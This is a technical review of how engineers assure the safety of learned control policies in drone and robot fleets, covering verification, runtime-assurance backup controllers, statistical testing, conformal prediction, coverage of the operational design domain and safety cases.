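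1. Assume a bound on each vehicle's motion, for example that a drone flying between two points stays inside a given corridor. Then prove that the coordination software never lets two vehicles use overlapping corridors at the same time.
2. Check for each type of vehicle, using data from simulations, that it really does stay inside its bound.

The proof in step 1 holds for a learned policy, a conventional autopilot or a mixture, as long as every vehicle stays within its bound. Hsieh used this approach for deliveries by ground vehicles and quadrotors together, and for an air-traffic protocol that keeps quadrotors and fixed-wing aircraft apart. An operator who adds a new type of drone has to repeat only step 2 for it.

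This is the most practical way to get a group-level proof when nobody can verify the policy itself, but the proof covers only the coordination software. The evidence about the learned policy comes from step 2 and is statistical. If a gust pushes one drone out of its corridor, the guarantee no longer applies to any drone nearby.

The approach also requires corridors wide enough for the worst motion the bound allows, so it suits delivery routes better than a dense swarm flying through a forest.

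### Model checking a whole swarm

Some requirements apply to the swarm as a whole rather than to any particular robot or pair. In the cloakroom from the first section, for example, robots must not block the fire exit, and it doesn't matter which robot does it. Model checking can test such a requirement by exploring every state of a simplified model of the swarm.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) models five cloakroom robots. Each robot is in one of six states: searching for a carrier, picking it up, dropping it off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of those three tasks. The model counts how many robots are in each state without tracking which ones, which reduces 7,776 combinations to 252. With 100 robots, it would reduce about 10⁷⁷ combinations to fewer than 100 million.

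The team also used simulation to estimate the model's probabilities of moving from one state to another. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds, and sorted the averaged probabilities into five levels. The program PRISM then calculated how likely the swarm was to break each rule within a given time.

Model checking with PRISM showed that the robots do enter the forbidden zone by the fire exit, and that they spend more time avoiding things than working. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that so much avoidance could keep a swarm permanently busy without getting anything done, a liveness failure that a collision check would not detect.

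The team then ran five trials with real robots, which also broke the fire-exit rule, as the model had predicted. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 73 seconds per trial, compared with 46 seconds in the detailed simulator. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11. Model checking is exhaustive for the model, but its probabilities are only as accurate as the simulations behind them, which were too favourable here. The robots followed hand-written rules. The same method could describe a swarm with learned policies because it uses only the robots' observed behaviour, but for that reason it would prove nothing about the network.

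### What stays outside the proofs

The ACAS Xu networks receive a handful of numbers, but a policy that uses a camera may receive an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Hsieh calculates that there are about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ such images. The main obstacle, however, is that proving a network recognises a person requires a mathematical definition of which images show one, in any light and from any angle, and nobody knows how to write that definition. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and its network as a single unit that estimates a position, and measures the error against the true position in simulation. A proof about the rest of the system can then assume a limit on this error.

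Proofs model wind the same way, as a disturbance with an assumed limit. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in randomly varying wind, and it performed very well on average. Only when they tried to prove it safe did they discover that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail. Even a successful proof would not have covered gusts beyond the assumed limit.

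The equations of motion may also be wrong. Dong and colleagues' simplest robots change velocity instantly, and none of the multi-robot models described here includes downwash. Simplified models are more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. If ACAS Xu causes collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, better conditions won't prevent them. A proof of safety under the same assumptions wouldn't show that the system is safe when the sensors are noisy and the intruder turns.

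Finally, the requirement can be wrong or incomplete. When Reluplex found 35 networks that broke the rule about distant, slower intruders, the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the rule too strict. A requirement can also be too lenient. Teuber and colleagues leave cases where the network advises "clear of conflict" out of their proofs, so a network that fails to give a warning could still pass. They also note that earlier researchers had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, before anyone replaced its table with a network. The safety nets in the next section guarantee that a network's advice always matches such a table, so they would not correct a mistake in the table.

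## Can a simpler backup controller keep a learned one safe?

When nobody can prove that a learned policy is safe, engineers can pair it with a simpler backup controller that has some provable properties. A monitor switches control to the backup before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach, called runtime assurance, as a practical complement to verification while complete proofs for realistic learned systems remain out of reach. It can protect a single vehicle if the backup takes over in time. Groups are harder to protect because a backup that works perfectly on one drone may not prevent collisions with its neighbours.

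### The parts and the switching rule

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard, traces the idea of a simpler backup controller to the Simplex architecture of 1998. Simplex combines a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). When an action is unsafe, Simplex switches to the safe controller until the danger has passed, whereas a barrier-function filter adjusts the action.

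Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give an exact switching rule. The monitor runs every Δ seconds and does one of three things:

- If the untrusted controller is in charge, the monitor works out every state the robot could reach in the next 2Δ seconds, whatever that controller does. If any of them lies outside the safe set, the backup takes over.
- If the backup is in charge, the monitor checks whether the robot has reached a smaller set, from which no action could leave the safe set within 2Δ seconds. If it has, the untrusted controller gets control back.
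- Otherwise nothing changes.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A drone flying at 3 m/s towards a wall 10 cm away is outside this set, although it has not yet hit anything. The monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking only the next state may be too late, because vehicles have inertia. The switching rule covers the next 2Δ because up to Δ may pass before the next check and up to another Δ before the backup runs.

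Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 3 m/s and can speed up or brake at 3 m/s². If it brakes at once, it needs 1.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to allow for two intervals, or 0.2 seconds, of full acceleration towards the wall. The drone would cover 0.66 m in that time and reach 3.6 m/s, then need another 2.16 m to stop. The backup must therefore take control 2.82 m from the wall. With a check every half second, that distance rises to 10.5 m, which leaves the untrusted controller much less room to operate.

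The safety proof's only assumption about the untrusted controller is the range of commands it can issue. This makes the method suitable for neural networks, but the proof establishes nothing about the network itself. The guarantee depends on the backup controller, the timing and the accuracy of the position estimates.

### 109 rescues and 34 crashes

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a surveillance drone in a simulated city. The untrusted parts included an off-the-shelf autopilot, which overshot its turns at speed, and a route planner that the team had planted bugs in. A separate monitor tracked the battery's charge and landed the drone if further flying might leave too little for a landing.

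On one course, the drone took 10 seconds using only the untrusted controller, which could hit obstacles, and 24 seconds using only the backup. With runtime assurance it took 14 seconds, 40% longer than with the untrusted controller alone.

In a longer test of 104 simulated hours, the untrusted parts were in charge more than 96% of the time. Backups took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, or about once an hour. The drone crashed 34 times, and each time the monitor had ordered the switch but the computer did not run the backup soon enough. If the 109 rescues do not include the crashes, as the team's description suggests, the backup came too late in about a quarter of emergencies.

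The proof assumes that the backup runs on time, so these crashes do not contradict it. The team expected that a real-time operating system, which controls exactly when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one. The simulation was also easier than real flight because it had no wind and the obstacles were fixed at known positions.

### A verified backup and a table of corrections

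Kouskoulas and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory went further by proving that their backup controller, which takes over when an aircraft must act to avoid an imminent collision, produces a collision-free path. In work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the team applied the same approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental autonomous aircraft inside a test range. The watchdog predicts whether the aircraft will cross the boundary, since an aircraft at the boundary cannot turn on the spot. A boundary is an easier hazard than another aircraft because it stays still. The team's article gives no figures for how often either system takes over.

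Christensen and colleagues correct individual wrong answers instead of replacing the controller. Their safety nets are for networks that compress a table of correct advice, like the collision-avoidance networks in the previous section:

1. Before flight, the software runs the network on every entry in the table and compares the answers.
2. Wherever they differ, it stores the correct advice in a smaller table.
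3. In flight, it rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest entry and looks in the smaller table first.
4. If the entry is there, it uses the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's.

The networks for horizontal manoeuvres gave the right advice for 99.65% of about 2.2 million entries, and those for vertical manoeuvres for 97.77% of about 36 million. These percentages do not measure how often the corrections would apply in flight, because some entries come up more often than others in real encounters. The horizontal networks and their corrections take up about 5 MB and the vertical ones about 234 MB, compared with at least 4 GB for a system that uses only tables.

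The developers already know every entry that the network gets wrong, so a safety net doesn't depend on switching at the right moment. Christensen and colleagues argue that it also meets the European aviation regulator's request for a limit on a network's errors, because it limits them to zero across the whole table. Between entries, however, the advice depends on rounding. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s. At a similar level of detail, the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system, instead of 53,792.

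The method also needs a table of right answers to compare the controller with. Developers who train a swarm policy by reinforcement learning usually don't have one.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

Aviation has a published practice for runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, covers aircraft functions that have not gone through accepted design checks, including machine learning. The first edition appeared in 2017, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. Its main requirements are that the designer must:

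- work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can recover from it, and use the system only in those conditions
- set a switching threshold that keeps the aircraft within its safety limits throughout the recovery
- measure and allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- check all data before the monitor or the backup uses them
- ensure that exactly one controller is in command at any time, and that switching does not itself upset the aircraft.

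ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, preventing frequent switching, and not using the method to make up for a badly designed function, but it leaves the designer to choose the numbers.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and backup need the same level of assurance that the learned function would have needed, which is the highest level if the function's failure could be catastrophic. The method therefore moves the work of certification from the network to the parts around it, which is worthwhile only if those parts are much simpler than the network.

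US Air Force F-16s already carry an automatic system that fits this pattern. It takes over to avoid hitting the ground and then returns control. F3269 describes the human pilot as the function without assurance.

F3269 is written for a single runtime assurance system but allows several, as long as they do not compete to issue the same command. Two drones technically meet this condition because each controls only its own motors. But whether one drone's backup works can still depend on what the other drone does.

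### When the backup works and the drones still collide

Suppose two drones approach each other head-on at 3 m/s each, and each can brake at 3 m/s². They are 6 m apart when the first drone's monitor switches to a backup controller that brakes. The first drone stops after one second and 1.5 m, as designed. If the second drone does not brake, it flies 3 m in that second and hits the stationary drone half a second later. A larger initial gap would only delay the collision. If both drones had braked, they would have stopped 3 m apart.

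A proof that the backup stops the drone in time is enough to rule out hitting a wall. To rule out hitting another drone, the proof also needs an assumption about what that drone will do. Assuming that every drone brakes when its neighbour brakes is reasonable in a fleet with one operator and working monitors, but the assumption fails for a visiting drone or one whose computer has frozen. Without that assumption, the backup must move the first drone out of the way, and the move must work whatever the other drone does next. In Barthel Sorensen and colleagues' simulations, barrier filters often failed to protect aircraft from faster pursuers.

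A vehicle that moves out of another's way can also come into conflict with a third. Mehmood and colleagues simulated F-16s that used ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for encounters between two aircraft. Each aircraft used the networks to get turn advice for every other aircraft, then followed the advice for the closest one. With three aircraft, two came within 175 ft of each other, inside the 500 ft threshold for a near mid-air collision.

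### Checking one plan for the whole group

Black-Box Simplex, the method that Mehmood and colleagues propose, avoids this by checking the group's movements together. A central computer always holds a joint plan that it has already found to be safe. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes the next command for every robot.
2. The backup extends these commands into a longer plan. The plan has to end in a state that stays safe, for example with every robot moving in a straight line that crosses no other robot's line.
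3. The monitor simulates the plan. If no pair comes too close, this plan replaces the stored one and the robots carry out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the robots continue with the stored plan.

The robots follow only plans that have passed the check, so neither controller needs its own safety proof. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robots move.

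In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times. Every robot still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required separation of 1.7. In the F-16 simulations, the ACAS Xu networks served as the backup, and the required separation was 1,500 ft. With three aircraft, all stayed at least 1,602 ft apart, and with 15, at least 1,500.5 ft. An unsafe network can therefore be part of a safe system if a monitor checks its plans before the vehicles follow them.

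Computing time is one limit. A laptop simulated a single F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system chose new commands every two seconds. More computers would shorten the check. A central computer also needs a reliable link to every vehicle, which many swarms lack.

Recent hardware experiments have hardly tested this approach on groups of real robots. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) ran several fallback policies in parallel, first on a rover among pedestrians and then on a quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) flew up to five Crazyflies together, but without a filter. During training, a central filter had corrected the drones' actions, and the policy had learned to match its output. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones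 reached their goals without contact.

### When the position data are wrong

A monitor that uses the same position data as the policy can be wrong at the same time. Desai and colleagues assume that the data are accurate within known limits. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, with a policy that controlled only speed. False satellite-navigation positions, wrong by up to 60 m along each axis, hid approaching traffic. In the worst case, two drones in the same place could have opposite errors along both axes and appear almost 170 m apart, well over the required separation of 100 m.

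Zongo and Wei compared two remedies, both of which began by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data. In one, a hand-written barrier rule overrode the policy's command when necessary. In the other, the policy received that situation as its input and chose its own response. The override made almost no difference, but changing the input cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

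Zongo and Wei conclude that a policy that has learned to avoid conflicts should keep control. This may not apply to every backup, because the backup rule they tested looked only one second ahead and its only commands were to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The more successful remedy also provides no guarantee, because it relies on the policy to respond well.

A more general answer is to give the monitor different information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes using different algorithms or sensor types to reduce the failures that two controllers share. For example, a policy could use satellite positions while its monitor measures distances to neighbours with a laser. F3269's data checks also help, but a false position could pass them if it is consistent with the drone's other readings.

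### How much switching is too much?

If the backup is in charge most of the time, the learned controller has little value. Desai and colleagues' backup was in charge less than 4% of the time, but that was for a single drone among fixed obstacles, and the share could be much higher in a crowded group. With a check every 0.1 seconds, two drones flying head-on at 3 m/s each would have to switch to their backups 5.6 m apart, even if both then brake, which is twice the distance one drone needs when approaching a wall.

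Control can also switch rapidly between the two controllers. *SOTER*'s smaller return set prevents an immediate switch back to the backup, but it guarantees the untrusted controller only one interval of Δ seconds. Shrinking the return set further reduces switching but keeps the slower backup in charge for longer.

A better check can reduce unnecessary interventions. When four simulated F-16s followed the ACAS Xu networks directly, they stayed 5,342 ft apart, far more than necessary. With Black-Box Simplex, they came within 1,600 ft of each other, still farther apart than the safety limit, and flew closer to their intended routes. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions another design, Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends information to the main controller so that the backup needs to take over less often.

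A controller that adapts in flight can also work against its own safeguard by treating each safety correction as a disturbance to cancel. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) address this by including the correction in the motion that the learned part tries to match, so that it no longer registers as an error. They tested their method on a model of one fixed-wing drone. The method does not solve the lack of progress that worried Kouskoulas and colleagues.

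### Where can a drone wait?

Many ground robots stop their wheels when a safety-rated scanner detects a person. A drone that stops its motors falls.

The filter in *FastBridge* (2026) checks that a quadrotor's backup will end in a hover clear of obstacles. But hovering drains the battery, so the drone eventually needs a place to land and a clear route to it. Desai and colleagues treat this as a separate hazard with its own monitor and backup.

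Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of them could fly in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene. Their simulated F-16s start with a plan of this kind. The plan counts as safe forever in the simulation, but real aircraft could follow it only until they ran out of fuel.

The safest remaining option may be to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone study in which the backup terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. This protects people on the ground but sacrifices the drone. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to state whom or what the backup protects, and for how long.

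### When many backups act at once

Satellite jamming, a gust or a software fault can trigger every backup in a fleet at once. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* warns that methods developed for single machines may not protect fleets. Its example is a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, when as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in a river after a technical fault. Landing was a poor backup for hundreds of drones over water, though it may be a good one for a single drone over a field.

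One solution is to reserve a separate height or corridor for each drone's backup, much like the corridors Hsieh uses to prove coordination software safe. Simultaneous backups then cannot conflict, provided that the drones can reach their reserved spaces without crossing paths. A dense swarm may not have enough room for these reserved spaces.

The other is a joint plan like the one in Black-Box Simplex. If every drone carried a copy, the fleet could follow the plan even after losing its radio link. But a drone that had missed the latest update would follow an older plan than its neighbours, and their paths might cross. Mehmood and colleagues' simulations avoid this problem because one computer commands every vehicle. Desai and colleagues leave multi-robot systems and coordinated switching between several protected components to future work.

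## How much testing would show that a fleet is safe enough?

Proofs and backup controllers depend on assumptions about wind, delays and neighbouring robots, so operators also want direct evidence of how often the whole fleet fails. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a million hours, a fleet must run for about three million hours in total without one. A thousand robots could do that in about four months, but only if their failures are independent and nobody changes the software. Fleets that share a learned policy rarely meet either condition. Engineers therefore also search for failures deliberately, measure how much of the operational design domain their tests have covered, and combine the evidence in a safety case.

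### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN), which is about 5% when λN = 3. After N hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Hours for each of 1,000 robots |
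|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 3,000 (about 4 months) |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3 million (about 340 years) |

The last row matches the collision target that Giacomossi and colleagues set for their search swarm. The same rule applies to flights. Zhang and colleagues' six Crazyflies swapped places 40 times without a collision, but that result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 7% per flight.

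Each failure during the test makes it longer. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so a fleet that crashes once needs 4.7 million hours in total to meet the one-in-a-million target. The test also has to use groups of the size that the safety claim covers. A hundred separate groups of ten drones collect 1,000 drone-hours every hour, but they provide no evidence about 1,000 drones in one swarm.

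*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a typical aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies of a system with that failure rate ran at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low.

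### A thousand drones in the same weather

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 delivery drones share a policy that cannot handle a certain kind of gust. Such a gust reaches the city once in 10,000 hours on average and brings down every drone. Over the long run, that is one crash per 10,000 drone-hours, or 100 times the one-in-a-million target. The chance that 3,000 hours pass without such a gust is 74%, so the fleet would probably log three million drone-hours without a crash and pass a test that a fleet this dangerous should pass less than 5% of the time. The test is misleading because the drones all fly in the same weather, so their three million drone-hours cover only 3,000 hours of it.

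Drones with shared weights can all have the same flaw, but sharing weights also lets an operator add up the hours of all the drones, which is valid only if every drone runs the same policy. Testing in many cities and seasons covers more varied weather, but it does not help with a satellite outage or a faulty map update that reaches every drone at once.

Giving the drones different policies would not guarantee that they fail independently either. Butler and Finelli argue that we cannot assume this even of separately written programs, and that proving it by experiment would again take an impractical amount of testing.

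Failures can also cluster in time on a single machine. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. Their statistical model therefore includes a separate probability that one failure follows another. They found that assuming that failures are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a system look safer than it is. In some cases, a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with a few failures, probably because an isolated failure followed by normal operation is evidence that failures do not come in runs, and a perfect record contains no such evidence.

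### Updates restart the count

The rule of three applies to one version of the software. If an operator retrains the policy every month, 1,000 robots collect at most about 730,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate never gets below about four per million hours.

Software engineers have long tried to predict reliability from the history of repairs instead. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The idea suits neural networks even less, because retraining changes many weights at once and can fix a network's behavior in one situation while breaking it in another.

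Some safety evidence can still count after an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes methods that use an earlier version's safe operation as evidence for the new version, if the assessor can justify assuming that the new version is an improvement. For a retrained policy, that assumption needs evidence too, and a higher average score in simulation is not enough. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a small amount of safe operation at each stage supports a slightly larger deployment at the next. This limits the harm while there is still little evidence.

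### How much is other evidence worth?

An assessor can have reasons to trust a fleet before testing it, such as a proof or a well-tested backup. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Zhao extend, combines this prior confidence with the test hours. The assessor only has to state how likely the fleet is to meet a strict engineering goal, and the method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit that statement.

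Suppose the limit is one failure in a million hours and the engineering goal is one in ten million. An assessor who is 50% confident that the fleet meets the goal needs about 3.3 million hours without a failure to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts at 90% needs 0.8 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.7 million. Verification that justifies a higher initial confidence therefore reduces the testing needed.

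That justification is the difficult part for learned controllers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operating experience more important. The paper's main example is autonomous cars. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles by then, and more than 10 billion in simulation. Twenty million miles without a given type of accident would give an upper bound on its rate of about one per 7 million miles. The simulated miles would give a much lower bound, but only if the simulator is accurate.

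The records also need enough detail to show whether a safety monitor failed by missing a danger or by intervening when there was none. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only "failure", even an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Logs of successful interventions are also hard to interpret, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in simulation. The same uncertainty applies to the 109 rescues in Desai and colleagues' drone tests.

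### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly test situations that almost any policy can handle. Bak and Tran's backward search found ACAS Xu collisions that random simulation missed, but it works only on systems small enough to analyse exhaustively. For larger systems, engineers still use simulation but choose the trials differently.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that controls the environment. At each step, this policy chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses reward for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. Engineers used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, and found simulated encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions. The method gives developers examples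 of failures to study, but it doesn't estimate how often the system will fail.

Rare-event simulation estimates how often failures occur. One version, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then adjusts the result for how rare they really are. Suppose a severe gust occurs in 1 flight in 10,000. Engineers simulate 2,000 flights, half of them with a gust, and 100 of the 1,000 flights with a gust crash. The crash rate in gusts is therefore 10%, and since only 1 flight in 10,000 has a gust, gusts crash 1 flight in 100,000 overall. Ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 flights to produce a single crash of this kind. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have used importance sampling to test complete automated-driving systems. The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of gusts, so if gusts are really ten times as common, the true rate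 of these crashes is ten times the estimate.

Automated scenario search for swarms often uses an evolutionary method. Software generates starting positions, obstacles and robot faults at random and scores each simulated run by the smallest gap between any two robots. It then makes small changes to the most dangerous scenarios and runs them again. A related tool, SwarmFlawFinder, sends an extra drone to disturb a simulated swarm. Its developers used it to find previously unknown flaws in several hand-written swarm algorithms.

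A scenario test can replace a great deal of flying if we know how often the scenario occurs. Suppose two drones meet head-on in a narrow passage once in 1,000 hours. If a policy passes 3,000 random versions of this meeting, the chance of a collision in each one is at most about 1 in 1,000, so head-on meetings cause at most about one collision per million hours. The 3,000 short simulations replace three million flight hours, but only for this scenario and only if the simulator is accurate. They don't cover scenarios that nobody listed, which also contribute to the fleet's failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares scenario testing with accumulated miles for autonomous cars and finds that neither always works better.

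### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the error of a prediction without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of errors. Suppose a drone predicts where its neighbour will be one second later:

1. The team makes 99 test flights that played no part in building the predictor, and records one prediction error from each.
2. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
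3. It takes the 95th as the limit. Say this is 30 cm.
4. On the next flight, the drone assumes that its neighbour could be anywhere within 30 cm of the predicted position.

If the new flight is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is within 30 cm is at least 95%. The predictor can be a neural network of any size.

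The 95% is an average over flights. If 5% of flights are gusty, the limit could hold on every calm flight and fail on every gusty one. The 95% also applies to only one prediction. With ten drones that each have a 95% limit, the chance that all ten limits hold could be as low as 50%. The team can fix this by recording the largest error of any drone over each whole flight, which usually gives a wider limit. Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data when failures must be rare. A limit that fails at most once in a million flights requires 999,999 calibration flights.

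The argument also depends on the new flight being exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Stronger wind, a larger swarm or a retrained policy breaks this condition. A safety filter that uses the limit can also break the condition, because the filter changes where the drones fly. More robust versions widen the limit to allow for changes in conditions up to a chosen size, but someone has to justify that size.

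In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used the method to filter the throttle commands of a learned controller in a simulated F-16. The aircraft had to keep its airspeed within a narrow band at the end of each run. In the hardest test, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the conformal filter, 15 of 20 with a simpler filter that only limits how fast the throttle changes, and 12 of 20 with no filter. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish the two filters reliably.

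Beirami and Islam's set-up does not support their description of the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. The error limit covered only a single step, while the filter looked six steps ahead, and it allowed 30% of errors to exceed it. They also calibrated the limit on normal flights without the filter, then tested the filter with different aerodynamics, more noise and longer delays. The filter evidently helped under those conditions, but the calibrated probability no longer applied.

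### How much of the domain have the tests reached?

A million test flights in calm weather would not test a fleet in wind. The European aviation regulator, EASA, therefore wants developers to show that their tests cover the whole "operational design domain". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA uses this term for the conditions in which the learned component operates, and "operational domain" for those in which the whole system operates.

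In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a way to measure this coverage:

1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Use these relationships to exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless.
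4. Divide each parameter's range into intervals, or bins, with narrower bins where small differences affect safety more.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test. Coverage is complete when none is empty, and the list of empty combinations tells the team what to test next.

The team tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs gave 55.3 million combinations. The team reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advisory. Excluding encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically or could not reach the same altitude in time left 76,416 combinations. With 10 seconds left, for example, an aircraft that can climb at 3,200 ft per minute can close a gap of only about 530 ft.

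The team had 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations, but they covered only 2,001 of these combinations (2.62%). The low figure is not surprising, since nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that a large number of tests can leave most of a domain untested.

Some of the reductions are questionable. Stefani and colleagues write that the method keeps every safety-relevant combination, but an aircraft moving away from danger stays safe only if its next advisory does not turn it back. Teuber and colleagues found such a reversal in a similar system. Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky in a system that uses that advisory to choose the network, because a combination can count as covered after one test, even though the other networks were never tested on it.

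Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because a bin counts as covered even if the system failed the test. Swarms also have far more combinations to cover. If four numbers describe a neighbour's relative position and velocity in a plane, and each is divided into ten bins, one neighbour gives 10,000 combinations, two give 100 million and five give 10²⁰. A team could not test that many combinations, so it would have to group or exclude almost all of them, and each exclusion needs a justification as strong as the test it replaces.

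### A safety case for the learned part

A safety case has to connect all this evidence to a claim about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for a learned component. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted AMLAS for swarms in AERoS, the source of the cloakroom requirements in the first section. AERoS concerns emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions without being directly programmed.

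| | AMLAS: a learned component | AERoS: a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in its stated environment | The swarm meets the safety requirements assigned to it in its stated environment |
| Sub-claims | The detailed requirements, data and trained model are adequate, and the model still works once installed | The swarm-level requirements, test conditions and behaviour are adequate, and the behaviour carries over to real robots |
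| Evidence | Data reports, training records, independent tests, integration tests | Expert review, simulation, model checking, trials with real robots |
| Usual weak link | The requirements assigned to the component may be wrong | One robot's fault may become a group hazard in a way that nobody predicted |

AMLAS acknowledges a weakness in its argument, which assumes that the system's engineers have assigned the right safety requirements to the component. It leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. Errors can also arise when developers translate those requirements into something a network can learn. In one of the guide's examples, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. The detailed requirement is that every box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. A network could meet this requirement and still miss a pedestrian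 completely, because there would be no box to measure, so developers need a second requirement that covers missed pedestrians.

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The original AMLAS guide deals mainly with supervised learning, where developers can inspect a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data as it acts.

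*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the data set with three plans. The first sets out how to train the policy, including which simulator to use. The second describes the developers' own tests. The third is a verification plan, which a separate team writes and keeps from the developers so that they cannot tune the policy to pass.

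In the example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials, and they passed it to the verification team. That team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle. In the trials that started close to the obstacle, the vehicle reached its goal only 57.6% of the time, and its average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 to 23.5 steps. The team concluded that the developers should revise the plans.

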